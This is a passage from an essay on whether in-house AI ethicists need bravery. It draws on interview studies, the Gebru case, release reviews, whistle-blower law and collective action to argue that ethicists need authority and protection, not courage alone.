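Many interviewees said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership. One said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a product launch. Another said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant missing a deadline that leadership had set with investors in mind. When they began, the budgeting app's engineers could easily have counted only repaid loans as successes, but making that change a month before launch would mean retraining the model and explaining the delay to the finance team.

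Companies also judge teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and the benefits of ethics are hard to put in those terms. James, an intern at a company that made money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw none while he was there. Gambelin wants ethicists to tell the board that a harmful product will hurt the company in the long run, but James's experience suggests this is hard to show.

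Constant reorganisation was another obstacle. James had three bosses in three months. A manager with formal authority can keep working through such changes, but an ethics entrepreneur depends on allies, and a reorganisation can suddenly move them to other teams.

Gambelin's argument also assumes that the ethicist takes part in the company's decisions. Courage doesn't help an ethicist who isn't invited to the meeting. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own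 company. Six acquaintances are too few to show how common this is.

### Who bears the risk

Dave, as the study calls him, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He realised that if a fault surfaced near or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and have to blow the whistle, with "no protections in place". This stress was one reason he left. He added that ethics workers often have to tell a team to abandon a product, although they are not senior enough to make that decision.

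Dave expected to have to speak and saw that the company had arranged for him to do it alone, so it would be unfair to say that he simply lacked bravery. His departure also suggests that a company that relies on bravery may lose the people who have it. Those who suffer for objecting have a reason to leave that their quieter colleagues don't, so a company can end up with a timid ethics team even if it hired brave people.

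Ali and colleagues conclude that the risk falls hardest on people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most invested in the work had often experienced discrimination. They were therefore more likely to feel they had to speak up, and they could face a worse response when they did. Some of the pushback Ayesha received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist and misogynist threads on Reddit, and she felt she had to answer it gracefully because of her position.

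This evidence is about the risks people perceived. The researchers did not compare how often companies dismissed or passed over ethics workers from different groups. Perceived risk still matters here, because people decide whether to object based on what they expect to happen to them.

Many of the interviewees had in mind the case of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gambelin's essay had appeared online two months earlier, so it could not have been a response to the case. The case fits Gambelin's description of what people can lose by speaking up, although the dispute was about publishing research rather than launching a product. It also shows that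 a strong reputation may not protect an employee. Many Google workers publicly condemned what had happened, but Gebru did not return.

Speaking up can also wear people down in less dramatic ways. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis (Malone-Gawu, 2025), describes "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of repeatedly raising fairness with colleagues who care mainly about deadlines and targets. One participant said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Women and members of racial minorities reported greater strain, particularly when their teams expected them to speak for everyone who was absent.

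The thesis is a small study of AI practitioners in general, including data scientists, managers and consultants. Malone-Gawu reports nine interviews but lists ten participants, and does not say how many described fatigue. Even so, the idea of fatigue complicates Gambelin's claim that speaking up becomes easier with practice. An ethicist may become less afraid of objecting but also less willing to, because earlier objections changed nothing.

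Burema found the in-house job difficult even at an academic institution, where there was presumably less pressure to launch products. The ethicist had to be an auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator at once. These roles can conflict, since an auditor has to report a colleague's mistake while a collaborator needs that colleague's goodwill. Burema suggests treating the job as ethnographic fieldwork, studying the institution from within as an anthropologist might study a community. An ethicist who did this could learn who really makes the decisions and when to approach them, but would still need those people to listen.

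### How much ethicists change products

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly whether ethics work affects what companies sell. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers or product managers. Their employers had made some progress since Gambelin wrote. Several had formal release reviews, in which product teams documented possible harms and designated people had to approve each stage.

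The reviews helped, but the product teams usually made the final decision. One scientist joined a major project three months before its launch, and the company told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another interviewee's team added a fairness measure to the system engineers used to test products, then found that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem.

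Ethics workers did win some arguments. On one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and outputs. The product team refused to restrict a feature that it saw as a selling point, but accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. People may disagree about whether this was a success, but the product was at least safer than it would otherwise have been.

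The most effective argument was that the law required a change. One interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics workers also got further when they could present a fault as a product quality problem, or when a scandal had already broken. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because it deals with harms that also threaten the company and neglects many others. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if fairness would seriously hurt the product's results and there was no near-term legal risk.

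The ethicist at the budgeting app faces this problem, because the loan advertisement is both lawful and profitable. Such cases call for the most bravery, but Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had the least success in them.

Some interviewees didn't want the power to decide. They thought their job was to give product managers accurate information, and that the managers were better placed to weigh ethics against cost and usefulness. This view is reasonable when the question is how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but less convincing when the manager's bonus depends on launching the product. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that some ethics workers may have come to endorse a limited role because they had never had a larger one.

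### Someone still has to speak

Gambelin has a good reply to all this. Most companies have not given their ethicists authority or protection, and harmful products will come out before they do. Someone has to object in the meantime, and her essay describes what that person needs. The studies also support her description of the job. The people in them stand alone and fear for their careers, which is why she thought ethicists would need bravery.

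Individual effort can also help to create better procedures. Ahlawat and colleagues found that some release reviews began as voluntary exercises, and ethics workers had to go from team to team, "banging on virtual doors", to persuade people to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with the support of leadership, and might have stayed optional without it. But there might have been no reviews for leaders to support if the ethics workers had not persisted.

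So bravery and authority each make the other more useful. Suppose an ethicist objects to every harmful product she sees. Each time, she has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the launch and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of losing her job. She has only about a one in three chance of having stopped even one product by the time she loses her job. If the company gives her enough authority to raise the 5 per cent to 50 per cent, that chance rises to about nine in ten, although she is no braver. An ethicist who never objects stops nothing, however much authority she has. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that wants fewer harmful products may do better to give its ethicist more authority than to look for someone braver.

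The reply therefore supports Gambelin's account of the job better than it supports bravery as a solution. It is fair to tell an ethicist that she will need courage, but an employer who reads the same advice may conclude that the company has done its part by hiring a courageous person. Rismani and Moon address this employer when they call for organisational support.

### Changing the ethicist's position

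The most direct remedy is to give ethicists the power to stop a launch. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose ways for outsiders to tell whether a company's ethics office has power or exists for show. One test is whether the office can refuse to approve a project, and whether it has ever done so. Another is what would happen if the company closed the office. If everyone else could carry on as before, the office probably had little power.

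Their main example of an office without power is the AI advisory council that Google announced in March 2019. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google was free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people criticised its choice of members. Brave members could have criticised Google's products at every meeting, but they would have had no power to stop a product.

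An ethicist who can veto a product still needs bravery, because she has to use that power against colleagues who want to launch it, and perhaps against the executive who sets her salary. Biddle and colleagues recognise that a company may follow its ethical principles only when convenient, or that wrongdoers may take over a powerful ethics office and use it to protect themselves. They therefore also ask who can dismiss the ethics staff and whether employees are free to criticise the company.

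An ethicist needs less bravery when she reviews a project early. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, since the team could change direction before it had much to lose. At the budgeting app, an early review could have corrected the way the engineers trained the model. It would have helped less if the managers had wanted from the start to sell loans to people at their most desperate. The ethicist would then have had to oppose the whole project, though at least she could have done so before the finance team was counting on the money.

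Some in-house philosophers now work at an even earlier stage, on research. Iason Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at the company, works on machine minds and on relationships between people and AI, according to his CV (Shevlin, 2026). Such research can identify a problem years before anyone has a product to defend. But product teams still have to use it, and many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found academic work on fairness and similar topics hard to apply to their products.

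Legal protection for whistle-blowers, which Ali and colleagues recommend, would help someone in Dave's position. It would be most useful where confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. A right to speak to a regulator or the public would let employees raise those concerns elsewhere.

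How much whistle-blower laws help depends on what they cover. They commonly protect people who report lawbreaking or a danger to the public. The loan advertisement breaks no law, so a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not protect the budgeting app's ethicist if she told a newspaper about it. Even a broader law might only let her sue after the company dismissed her, and it could not make her colleagues take her seriously in the launch meeting. A law against such advertisements would do more for the customers, because the company's lawyers would then have to object.

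Ali and colleagues put more hope in collective action, such as the 2024 letter, than in individuals. A company can punish one critic more easily than a group. Biddle and colleagues add that workers who are hard to replace can strengthen an ethics office by threatening to strike or resign. Many ethicists lack this leverage on their own, but the engineers who build the product often have it. Wright's proposal to spread several ethicists through a company would give each of them some allies, though fewer than if the engineers joined them.

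Collective action still needs someone to start it, and the first person to suggest a joint objection takes a risk that the tenth person to join does not. Timing also matters. Gebru's colleagues protested after she had lost her job. The budgeting app's ethicist would do better to talk to the engineers before the launch meeting. If three engineers agreed to say that they would not release the model as it stood, the finance team would have to respond to an objection from people it needed for the launch.
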